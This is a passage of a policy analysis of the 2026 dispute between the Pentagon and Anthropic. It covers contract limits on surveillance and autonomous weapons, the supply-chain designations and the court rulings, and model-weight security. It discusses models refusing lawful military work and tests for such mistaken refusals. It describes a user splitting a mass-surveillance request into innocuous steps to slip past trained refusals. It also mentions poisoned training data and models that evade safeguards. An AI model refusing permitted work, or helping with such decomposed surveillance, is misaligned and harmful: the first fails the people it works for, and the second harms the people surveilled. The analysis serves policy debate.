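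A contract could avoid this by listing the subjects the model should still refuse to help with, and by requiring a test for mistaken refusals on a separate set of lawful military requests. The Pentagon would get a more useful tool, and both sides could check what the training had changed.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon bases its case on democratic accountability, which an AI company's executives lack. If every supplier set its own list of forbidden uses, officers would also have to remember which model they could use for which task, and a company could change its list with each new contract. Soldiers, unlike models, can be tried for breaking the laws of war, and the department says responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

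This argument is convincing where a company wants to approve or reject particular operations. Anthropic says it never did. It declined to sell its product for two purposes, and a supplier that does this sets policy only if the customer has no other supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon had almost no alternative, because Claude was the only model in use on its classified systems. Anthropic's exceptions therefore gave the company something close to a veto, at least for a while. By May the department had agreements with several competitors, and the same exceptions would have constrained it much less.

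The argument for leaving these decisions to elected government is also weaker where Congress has passed no law, because an "any lawful use" term then lets the department decide for itself how much autonomy it wants. Pentagon officials wrote both the weapons directive and the April targeting guide, and the public cannot read the guide.

Congress could fill the gap. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The bill failed a procedural vote in July, 50 to 46, when it needed 60 votes. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise with the House. If Congress does not pass a final version by 3 January 2027, the bill expires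 and the new Democratic majorities start again.

The Pentagon's other main argument is that a tool must not fail in the middle of an operation. A contract term cannot stop a program from running, and Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude on closed networks. But a trained refusal or a filter operated by the company can interrupt a mission, so on this point the Pentagon has more reason to worry about OpenAI's arrangement than about Anthropic's two exceptions. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by testing the model on its real tasks beforehand and keeping a second model ready.

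Anthropic's argument about weapons is that a model can also fail by being wrong. Amodei gave no error rates for Claude on military tasks, so his claim rests on the company's knowledge of its own product. Ramos (2026) reaches a similar view from experience. *We Shot the Wrong People* describes a battle in Afghanistan in which he commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. Intercepted radio messages, snipers and a machine-gun team seemed to confirm an enemy position. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that close combat on the ground demands judgment that AI lacks, though autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less to confuse them.

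His story can support either side, since a human made the mistake with better information than most commanders have. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have prevented it. But he believes more data and computing power will not solve the problem, while Amodei expects that reliability could improve, which makes Anthropic's exception for weapons temporary. A sensible contract would specify what evidence would end the exception, such as an error rate below a set limit in realistic trials that neither the company nor the office buying the weapon had run alone.

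An October 2026 report by Congress's auditors makes it harder to argue that a supplier can simply leave reliability to the Pentagon, although the department can answer that it already tests its weapons. The auditors examined how well the Pentagon follows its own AI guidelines, which come from a 2021 memo. They surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage.

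Later events have also undercut Parnell's statement that the Pentagon had no interest in autonomous weapons. Two months later the targeting guide described a possible future need for them, and on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A person may still choose the targets for many of its drones, but Anthropic had reason to think that the exception might matter in practice.

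Anthropic's description of surveillance law is sound. The weak point in its position is that closing a gap in the law, even an unpopular one, is still up to Congress, and Amodei himself notes that members of both parties object to the government buying Americans' data. But OpenAI's March amendment weakens the Pentagon's claim that such limits on surveillance are unworkable, because within days of rejecting Anthropic's terms the department agreed to a ban on using bought data to monitor Americans. Anthropic's exact wording is not public, so its version may have been harder to accept.

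### One request and three controls

Suppose an officer responsible for security at a naval base in Virginia has bought a year of phone-location records for everyone who came within five miles of the base. The records cover hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all of them ordinary residents. The officer asks a model to find people whose movements resemble scouting for an attack and to write a profile of each.

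The law might not stop this. The Navy bought the records, so on the government's reading it needed no warrant. Protecting a base from spies is also a legitimate military purpose. A Navy lawyer could still object that a search of everybody in the area is too broad, or that the Navy may not keep files on people with no link to a foreign power. If the lawyer approves, a contract term allowing "any lawful use" would not prevent the search.

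Anthropic's exception should block the request, because the search is domestic and covers a whole population. The officer could reply that the search is counter-intelligence, which Anthropic supports. That would lead to the argument about grey areas that the Pentagon wanted to avoid. OpenAI's amended clause fits the case more closely because it specifically mentions purchased data. The officer would have to claim that the Navy was looking for foreign agents and was not deliberately tracking Americans.

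Both restrictions work only if somebody notices a prohibited request. Anthropic would not see the request on a closed network, so it would depend on a user or contractor to report it. OpenAI's filters or cleared staff might catch it, if they operate as the company describes.

The model's response depends on how the officer asks. If he describes the whole task, a model trained to avoid mass surveillance would probably decline. If he removes the place names and asks only which devices returned at odd hours, the model may treat the request as routine data analysis. He can then look up the devices' owners himself. A model that rarely refuses requests would probably help in both cases.

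| Control | Does it stop the request? | How the request could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Law and military policy | Perhaps | A lawyer accepts base security as the purpose |
| "Any lawful use" term alone | Only if the law does | The law allows the purchase and the search |
| Anthropic's exception | Yes, on paper | Nobody tells Anthropic |
| OpenAI's March wording | Probably, on paper | The Navy says the tracking of Americans was not deliberate |
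| Trained refusal | Perhaps | The officer splits the task into harmless-looking steps |

If the same officer asks about a foreign port where American ships are due to dock, the legal position changes and both companies' terms probably allow the work. But the table of device numbers and times may look the same to the model in both cases. Refusing would obstruct a lawful task that might protect a crew, but a model trained to help with it would probably help with the Virginia records too.

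## What the government can do when a company refuses

On 24 February 2026, three days before Anthropic's deadline, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that if the company did not accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to declare the same company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without its restrictions.

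A government can also simply end the contract, or restrict the company's business with other customers.

| Lever | Who uses it | What the government gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | The agency that signed it | Freedom to buy elsewhere | The product may remain inside other contractors' work |
| Excluding the supplier | The head of an agency | Removal of the product from its systems and its contractors' government work | The wording of the statute, its procedures and the Constitution |
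| Compelling the supplier | The President, or agencies he authorises | Delivery ahead of other customers | It may not reach the supplier's terms or the training of a new model |
| Restricting other business | For exports, the Commerce Department | Pressure on the company's income | It does not deliver a model |

### Ending the contract

The government can end most federal contracts for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. The parties to an other transaction agreement negotiate their own termination terms. In Anthropic's lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose a different AI supplier.

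The Pentagon also received Claude through Palantir and other contractors, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed the model. The government told the court that its ordinary purchasing powers did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Judge Rita Lin replied that the Pentagon's memo justifying the exclusion did not give this reason. She also pointed to debarment, the usual way to exclude an unfit contractor, which includes notice and a chance to respond. Contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf products, which might include the commercial version of Claude, so the Pentagon's concern had some basis.

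The Constitution also limits the government's freedom to stop buying from a company. An agency may not end a contract to punish a supplier's speech unless the agency's interest in operating effectively outweighs the supplier's right to speak. Judge Lin asked the government's counsel whether it would be unlawful to end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President, and counsel did not answer yes or no.

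### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

The government excluded Anthropic under two laws that use similar names for the danger but define it differently. The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, protects the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. Congress passed it because the computer industry had spread around the world and a supplier might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military equipment. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers purchasing across the government.

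| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Possible result | Someone spies through the system, blocks it, disrupts it or otherwise degrades it | Someone spies through the product, blocks it, disrupts it or otherwise manipulates it |
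| Where a supplier can challenge it | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

The words "adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy. "Any person" includes an American company acting in good faith, and "manipulate" can mean either tampering with something or just operating it.

Both laws require the agency head to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law lets the Secretary order defence contractors to stop all business with the excluded company.

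### The designations of March 2026

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to do so. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even in work unrelated to defence.

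The formal justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, completed a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determinations the next day. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, one for each statute. That morning Michael had sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

Civilian agencies had started to comply on the evening of Trump's order. The Treasury, the State Department and the government's personnel office cut off Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

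### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin temporarily blocked these measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. The government argued that such a hostile company might secretly "poison" a future version of its model. Lin found no evidence for this, and noted that many software suppliers could hide something in an update.

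Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires. He told six congressional committees that no milder measure would work, but did not say which ones he had considered. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and later explained that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for AI risks. His reasons also changed. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates.

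Her most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company that claims retaliation has to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

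Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government said it would have excluded Anthropic even if the company had refused quietly. But the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years without recording a security concern. It first raised the designation after the dispute became public, and it acted the day after Amodei published his refusal.

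Judge Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to answer before excluding it. The company could then have addressed the main concern in the memo by explaining that it had no access to Claude on the Pentagon's networks. The judge relied heavily on *Hesai*, in which the Washington appeals court had ruled nine days earlier that the Pentagon must normally warn a company before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

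The government won on a few points. Anthropic did not prove that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some agencies had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued against the ruling the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but it does less to justify Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for their civilian work.

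### The appeals court's ruling

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to a section 4713 designation go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses from the government later. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic challenged that decision too as a precaution.

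The same three-judge panel upheld the designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The DC Circuit majority read "manipulate" in a neutral sense, meaning to control something deliberately. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon may treat that control as a risk. Judge Katsas wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but the majority thought the supplier's motive did not matter under this statute.

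The majority cited tasks Claude had refused for government users and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

This is the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander cares whether a system works, not why its maker limited it. But there is little evidence of actual failures. The refusals Judge Lin described, at the federal public health agency, involved only the commercial version of Claude. She also recorded as undisputed that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon, whereas Katsas described the company as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Training can make a model more likely to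 refuse requests about a subject, but it does not let the company enforce a contract's terms on each individual request.

The court also accepted that milder measures would not be enough. The Pentagon could have examined each system that used Claude and removed the model only where a refusal would be dangerous. The majority thought Hegseth was entitled to prefer a "clean break" to the delay and cost of such a review, according to the National Law Review. The court allowed him to notify Anthropic afterwards because it considered the matter urgent. The war with Iran had begun within days of the break, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which makes it harder to see why Anthropic could not have been given a few days to respond.

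Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" has to be read with the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law although it had used "adversary" in the older one. But the text also supports Henderson, since the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing if any deliberate control over a product's function counts as manipulation. The practical consequences favour her reading. The National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also "deny" access, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. The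 government would still have to show that exclusion was necessary, but this case suggests that judges will give it wide latitude on that.

### Where the rulings conflict

The rulings on the two statutes are compatible because the statutes' definitions differ. Section 3252 requires a bad motive, but in the D.C. Circuit's view section 4713 does not. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Judge Lin could reasonably find no such motive.

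The courts disagree about whether the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Judge Lin found that the criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the two, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy by the company and acted only when the contract talks failed. Michael's memo contains support for both accounts, listing first Anthropic's contract terms and its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, and then the company's conduct in the press.

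Both rulings can stand for now because each court reviewed a different order, and the D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind a judge in California. Together they leave the Pentagon with the power it needed most:

| Measure against Anthropic | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Judge Lin granted relief against agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Struck down; the government conceded it had no legal basis |
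| Section 3252 designation | Struck down |
| Section 4713 designation | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

### What contractors have to do

The September ruling does not itself order any contractor to remove Claude. The ban applies to a contractor through clauses in its contracts, mainly FAR 52.204-30, and through contract changes or agency instructions. A company with such a clause may have to identify where it uses Anthropic's products in government work, report them, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells it to. This includes products built into another supplier's software.

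The clause covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract", but its reach is unclear. It clearly applies if engineers at a radar maker write the radar's software with Claude Code, but it does not apply if the company's sales staff use Claude to advertise a civilian product. It is harder to say whether it covers a payroll or accounting program that includes Claude and serves both parts of the business. Pentagon suppliers have also received forms on which to certify that they do not use Anthropic, and the wording of these forms varies.

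Some contractors may find it simpler to drop Anthropic altogether, so the ban can affect more work than it legally covers. This had started to happen before Judge Lin's first order in March. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

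Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. That estimate included Hegseth's general ban on doing business with the company, which Judge Lin blocked. The section 4713 designation alone should do less damage. It stayed in force throughout, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had meanwhile risen above $900 billion.

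### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's rules on notice, that the ruling conflicted with the court's own decisions on fair process, and that the judges had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The fair process argument looks strong, since the same court had insisted on advance notice in *Hesai* five weeks before, though the majority's answer is that war made Anthropic's case urgent.

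Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump opposed one, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

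The government filed its opposition on 18 November. It said the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court, Foretek reported. That position is hard to reconcile with the breadth of the September ruling, which could affect most companies that sell software to the government.

A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a rehearing, and courts rarely grant one. Morse expects this request to succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled when he wrote on 20 November. If it agrees to rehear the case, it could still uphold the designation, perhaps for narrower reasons.

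### Forcing a company to supply

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the President require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon uses this routinely for weapons parts and materials. In March 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid-19 patients. The Act also lets the President allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, pay for new production capacity, and demand information from companies. In 2023 the Biden administration used that last power in an executive order requiring AI developers to report large training runs, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

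Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, so a later order is valid only if Congress has extended the relevant power again. A company that wilfully disobeys a valid order commits a crime, but the Act's maximum fine is only $10,000.

How much the Act could help the Pentagon depends on what the Pentagon demands. The easiest order to defend would be one for more of a product Anthropic already sells, such as Claude Gov on its existing terms. If Anthropic were short of computing power, it would have to serve the Pentagon first. But the Pentagon already had Claude Gov and wanted different terms.

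The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, since it says it has never sold a model without one. The Pentagon could reply that the terms were negotiable, since the company already gave military customers a looser policy than everyone else. It could also argue that the Defense Production Act is broader than the department's rules.

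An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude trained to assist with mass surveillance would arguably be a new product. The government could point out that Anthropic already makes special models for national security customers. Anthropic might then argue that choosing what Claude will say is protected speech. Neither court had to decide any of this, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

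Even if the order is valid, a company forced to train a model might produce a poor one. Officials can check whether a factory has delivered 1,000 ventilators, but they would struggle to prove that reluctant researchers had trained a model badly. Compelling a company would therefore work best when the model is already finished.

Hegseth's threat also hurt the government in court. Judge Lin asked how a company could be essential to national security on 24 February and a possible saboteur three days later. A department can need a product and distrust its maker, but a government that believed Anthropic might poison its models would have little reason to force it to supply more of them.

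### Restricting a company's other business

Hegseth told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. He had no authority to order this, but contractors had reason to obey because the Pentagon could quietly decline to give them further work. Judge Lin called his demand a "secondary boycott". She cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which rejected the idea that officials can suppress speech by going after a group's business relationships.

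Export controls have a firmer legal basis. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, and it can impose the requirement on a single company by letter. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which would explain why the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to foreign nationals as well as foreign countries. In practice, the restriction made both models unavailable to all customers for a time.

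The reason was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, not the Pentagon's contract terms. The case shows how powerful the tool is, but not that officials have used it to win a contract dispute. Michael's October threat to use export controls against uncooperative AI companies suggests they might.

Such an export restriction would be harder for a company to challenge than a supply-chain designation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most licensing decisions from the general law on challenging federal agencies, one of the laws Anthropic used successfully in California. The company could still bring a constitutional claim. Michael's statement might help it, as Hegseth's post helped Anthropic, because the statement suggests that officials would restrict exports to punish a refusal, not because foreign access was dangerous.

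The Pentagon cannot restrict a company's exports on its own, because the Commerce Department issues the licences and must consider American exporters as well. A long restriction would also leave the company less money to develop its next model and push foreign customers towards its Chinese competitors.

### Effects on access and on other suppliers

During the negotiations, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but it kept the last two even after the threats and the designations. The Pentagon lost the only frontier model then in use on its classified systems and spent months replacing it.

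Pressure on one company could still make others more cooperative. By 1 May eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use", but most may have needed no persuading. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI even obtained stricter wording on surveillance within days of Anthropic's exclusion. The Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude, which probably improved OpenAI's bargaining position.

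The evidence that these levers drive suppliers away is also limited. Trade associations told the California court that contractors feared the same treatment "without any prior findings or process". Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's risks. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, as did former armed-service secretaries and retired senior officers. These are predictions by people who wanted Anthropic to win, and no leading AI company is known to have stopped selling to the Pentagon because of the case.

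The threat probably works better on contractors that depend on defence work. The government's position is weakest when a company has something the government cannot easily get elsewhere. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss possible work with Anthropic's new Mythos model, six weeks after the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk. The press reported at the time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

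The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also change how suppliers build their products. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, so might the filters OpenAI says it runs and updates on its Pentagon service. A supplier that fears a designation could give the Pentagon control of the filters and train its military model to refuse less. Commanders could then rely on the model more, but the supplier would have fewer ways to stop misuse. A supplier could also keep its newest model out of classified work and offer an older one that it could more easily do without. The Pentagon would then have a contractor that accepts all its terms, but a weaker model than the public can buy.

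## Guarding the models, keeping secrets and overseeing the work

Once the armed forces depend on a model, foreign intelligence services have more reason to steal or tamper with it. Its developer has to guard it as an arms maker guards a secret design, although most of its employees didn't expect that when they joined a software company. The developer has to protect the weights better, check staff more closely and limit what colleagues tell each other, which leaves fewer people able to notice when something goes wrong.

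### Protecting weights from foreign states

RAND's scale for the security of weights runs from one to five. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate how long a company would need to reach the top three levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time needed | Who can achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Moderately sophisticated ones | About one year | A company alone |
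| 4 | Highly sophisticated ones | Two to three years | A company alone |
| 5 | States with billion-dollar budgets | At least five years | A company with the help of national security agencies |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for security level five, assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of anything public. The attackers have years to work, up to $1 billion to spend, and access that a state has built up over decades. To withstand them, a company would need isolated computers at secure sites and help from counter-intelligence officers, who know how foreign intelligence services recruit insiders and infiltrate organisations.

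The standard also aims to keep the weights intact and available. An attacker might corrupt the training data to give a model a fault that appears only in certain situations, or disable a data centre and leave a commander without the model. Either could hurt the armed forces more than theft would, because they can still use a model after someone steals a copy.

The five-year figure is an expert judgement, and a government in a hurry might move faster, as it did at Hanford. But a company that started in early 2026 would finish in 2031 if it took five years, and OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The standard lists developers close to fully automating their research as a primary case for level five, so the most valuable weights may exist years before that level of protection is ready.

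The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, though it mentions other breaches, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because theft leaves the original files in place and may go unnoticed, and victims have reasons to keep quiet.

Some developers have made no public commitment to protect their model weights. Anthropic has, but its standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and states that use broad, untargeted methods. The company expects to need a higher standard against states that set out to steal its weights. A bill by Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the National Security Agency look for weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue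 guidance on protecting them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*.

### Who would pay

Companies have a commercial reason to pay for levels three and four, because the weights are their most valuable property. They have less reason to pay for level five, because each further layer of protection costs more and most of the benefit goes to the country instead of the company. The largest developers could probably raise the money, but they compete with one another, so none wants to spend it alone.

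Gekker and colleagues list several ways for the government to change this. It could build secure data centres for companies to use, pay part of the cost, offer tax relief, or promise to buy from companies that reach a given security level. It could also set a minimum security level for every developer, so that none would lose by complying. They suggest starting with the Department of Energy's laboratories, which already guard nuclear material and secrets. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits, and would gain from some of its recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

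In a fair division, companies would pay for what protects their own product, up to about level four, while the government would pay for the rest and supply help that only a state can give. But public money could also shift control to the state. If a company's best weights are stored in a government building, the state can lock the company out without owning the model. A supplier in a dispute like Anthropic's would then have a much weaker negotiating position. The lease could guarantee access, or the company could keep a second copy elsewhere, but that copy would need the same protection.

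### Vetting and clearances

Most technology companies check applicants' criminal records and past jobs. Government investigators also look into debts, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media. They may use a polygraph, and false answers can lead to prosecution. The investigators want to know whether somebody could bribe, blackmail or recruit the applicant.

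Vetting at the start is not enough. A proper identity check could have exposed the North Korean operatives who obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. But a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit was a real employee with legitimate access. Limits on what one person can copy and monitoring for unusual downloads are more likely to stop a thief like him.

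A company can choose among three levels of strictness in vetting staff. Formal clearances let staff handle classified material but take the longest. A lighter government check could cover only part of the usual investigation, such as links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The company could also run its own system of graded access for work that is sensitive but not classified. In every case, it helps to reduce the number of people who can access the model weights, since many researchers only need to send experiments to a server and read the results.

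Some of the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Some will not want an investigator to ask about their medical history, and the best researchers can easily find other work. Gekker and colleagues warn that excessive restrictions can slow research, drive away talent and leave a company dependent on a few people with clearances.

### Foreign researchers and divided teams

The United States gives security clearances only to its citizens, with narrow exceptions. A foreigner with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access, but not to top secret material. Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, and those who have not become citizens cannot join most classified work.

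Export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, but they can restrict what a company shows an employee on a work visa. Such restrictions can arrive suddenly, as the June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Read literally, that order would have covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

Employing foreign nationals carries a security risk, because a foreign government can threaten relatives who still live under its control. But citizenship is a crude test. The Manhattan Project depended on refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, and its spies included both Klaus Fuchs, who was born in Germany, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. Vetting individuals would keep more of the talent than a general ban, which would also send some researchers to competitors abroad.

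Clearances also limit what a company's employees can tell each other. Suppose a cleared engineer at a military base finds that the model misreads a certain kind of radar image. The people who could correct the base model have no clearance, so she cannot show them the image or explain the mission. She can make an artificial image that causes the same error and ask a security officer for permission to share it. If the error depends on secret details, she can correct only the military version, and her team may have to repeat the work with each new release of the base model.

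Safety reviewers and board members without security clearances cannot oversee a company's classified work, and a chief executive with a clearance may be unable to explain decisions about that work to them. A company that takes on much classified work therefore needs cleared people on its safety team and board as well as among its engineers.

### Senate bill S. 5601

In September 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed that the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report regularly on their security. Their bill, S. 5601, is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company has to meet two tests to fall under it:

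- It has, or seeks, Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total.
- It spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, counting affiliated companies, or it uses a model from a company that did.

Four invented companies show the effect:

| Company | Pentagon AI contracts | Three-year AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
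| Frontier developer | $200 million | $20 billion | Yes |
| Software firm that uses the developer's model | $150 million | $50 million | Yes, because of the model |
| The same firm with a smaller contract | $40 million | $50 million | No |
| Start-up with its own model | $150 million | $300 million | No |

The start-up is not covered even if its model runs on a classified network. Whether the companies with the 2025 awards are covered depends largely on whether officials count an award's ceiling or the much smaller sum the Pentagon has committed.

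A covered company would have to describe how it vets staff, limits access, secures its supply chain and prevents theft of or tampering with its weights, and say who has access to them. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) adds that the company would report when its models had evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. The company would submit all this information with each bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete.

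Urgent matters would have shorter deadlines. A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights, and the Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services committees. The company would have seven days to report a serious weakness or worrying behaviour in a model, starting when it found out that the problem was material.

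The bill's deadlines would have sped up the report of the July break-in at Hugging Face but not its discovery. The 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI found out about the break-in, a week later, and how soon a company finds out depends on how well it watches its own systems.

Suppliers may also hesitate to report weaknesses to a customer that can exclude them as a supply-chain risk. Congress could bar the Pentagon from punishing a company for reporting a flaw promptly, while still letting the Pentagon act on the flaw itself. The reports would also need protection, because a spy who obtained them all could see where each company's defences were weak.

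The bill would not require anyone to reach a particular security level, since its guidance on insider threats is voluntary. In June, Representative Jackson of Texas offered a less demanding House amendment. That amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), provides for similar guidance and states that contractors need not follow it.

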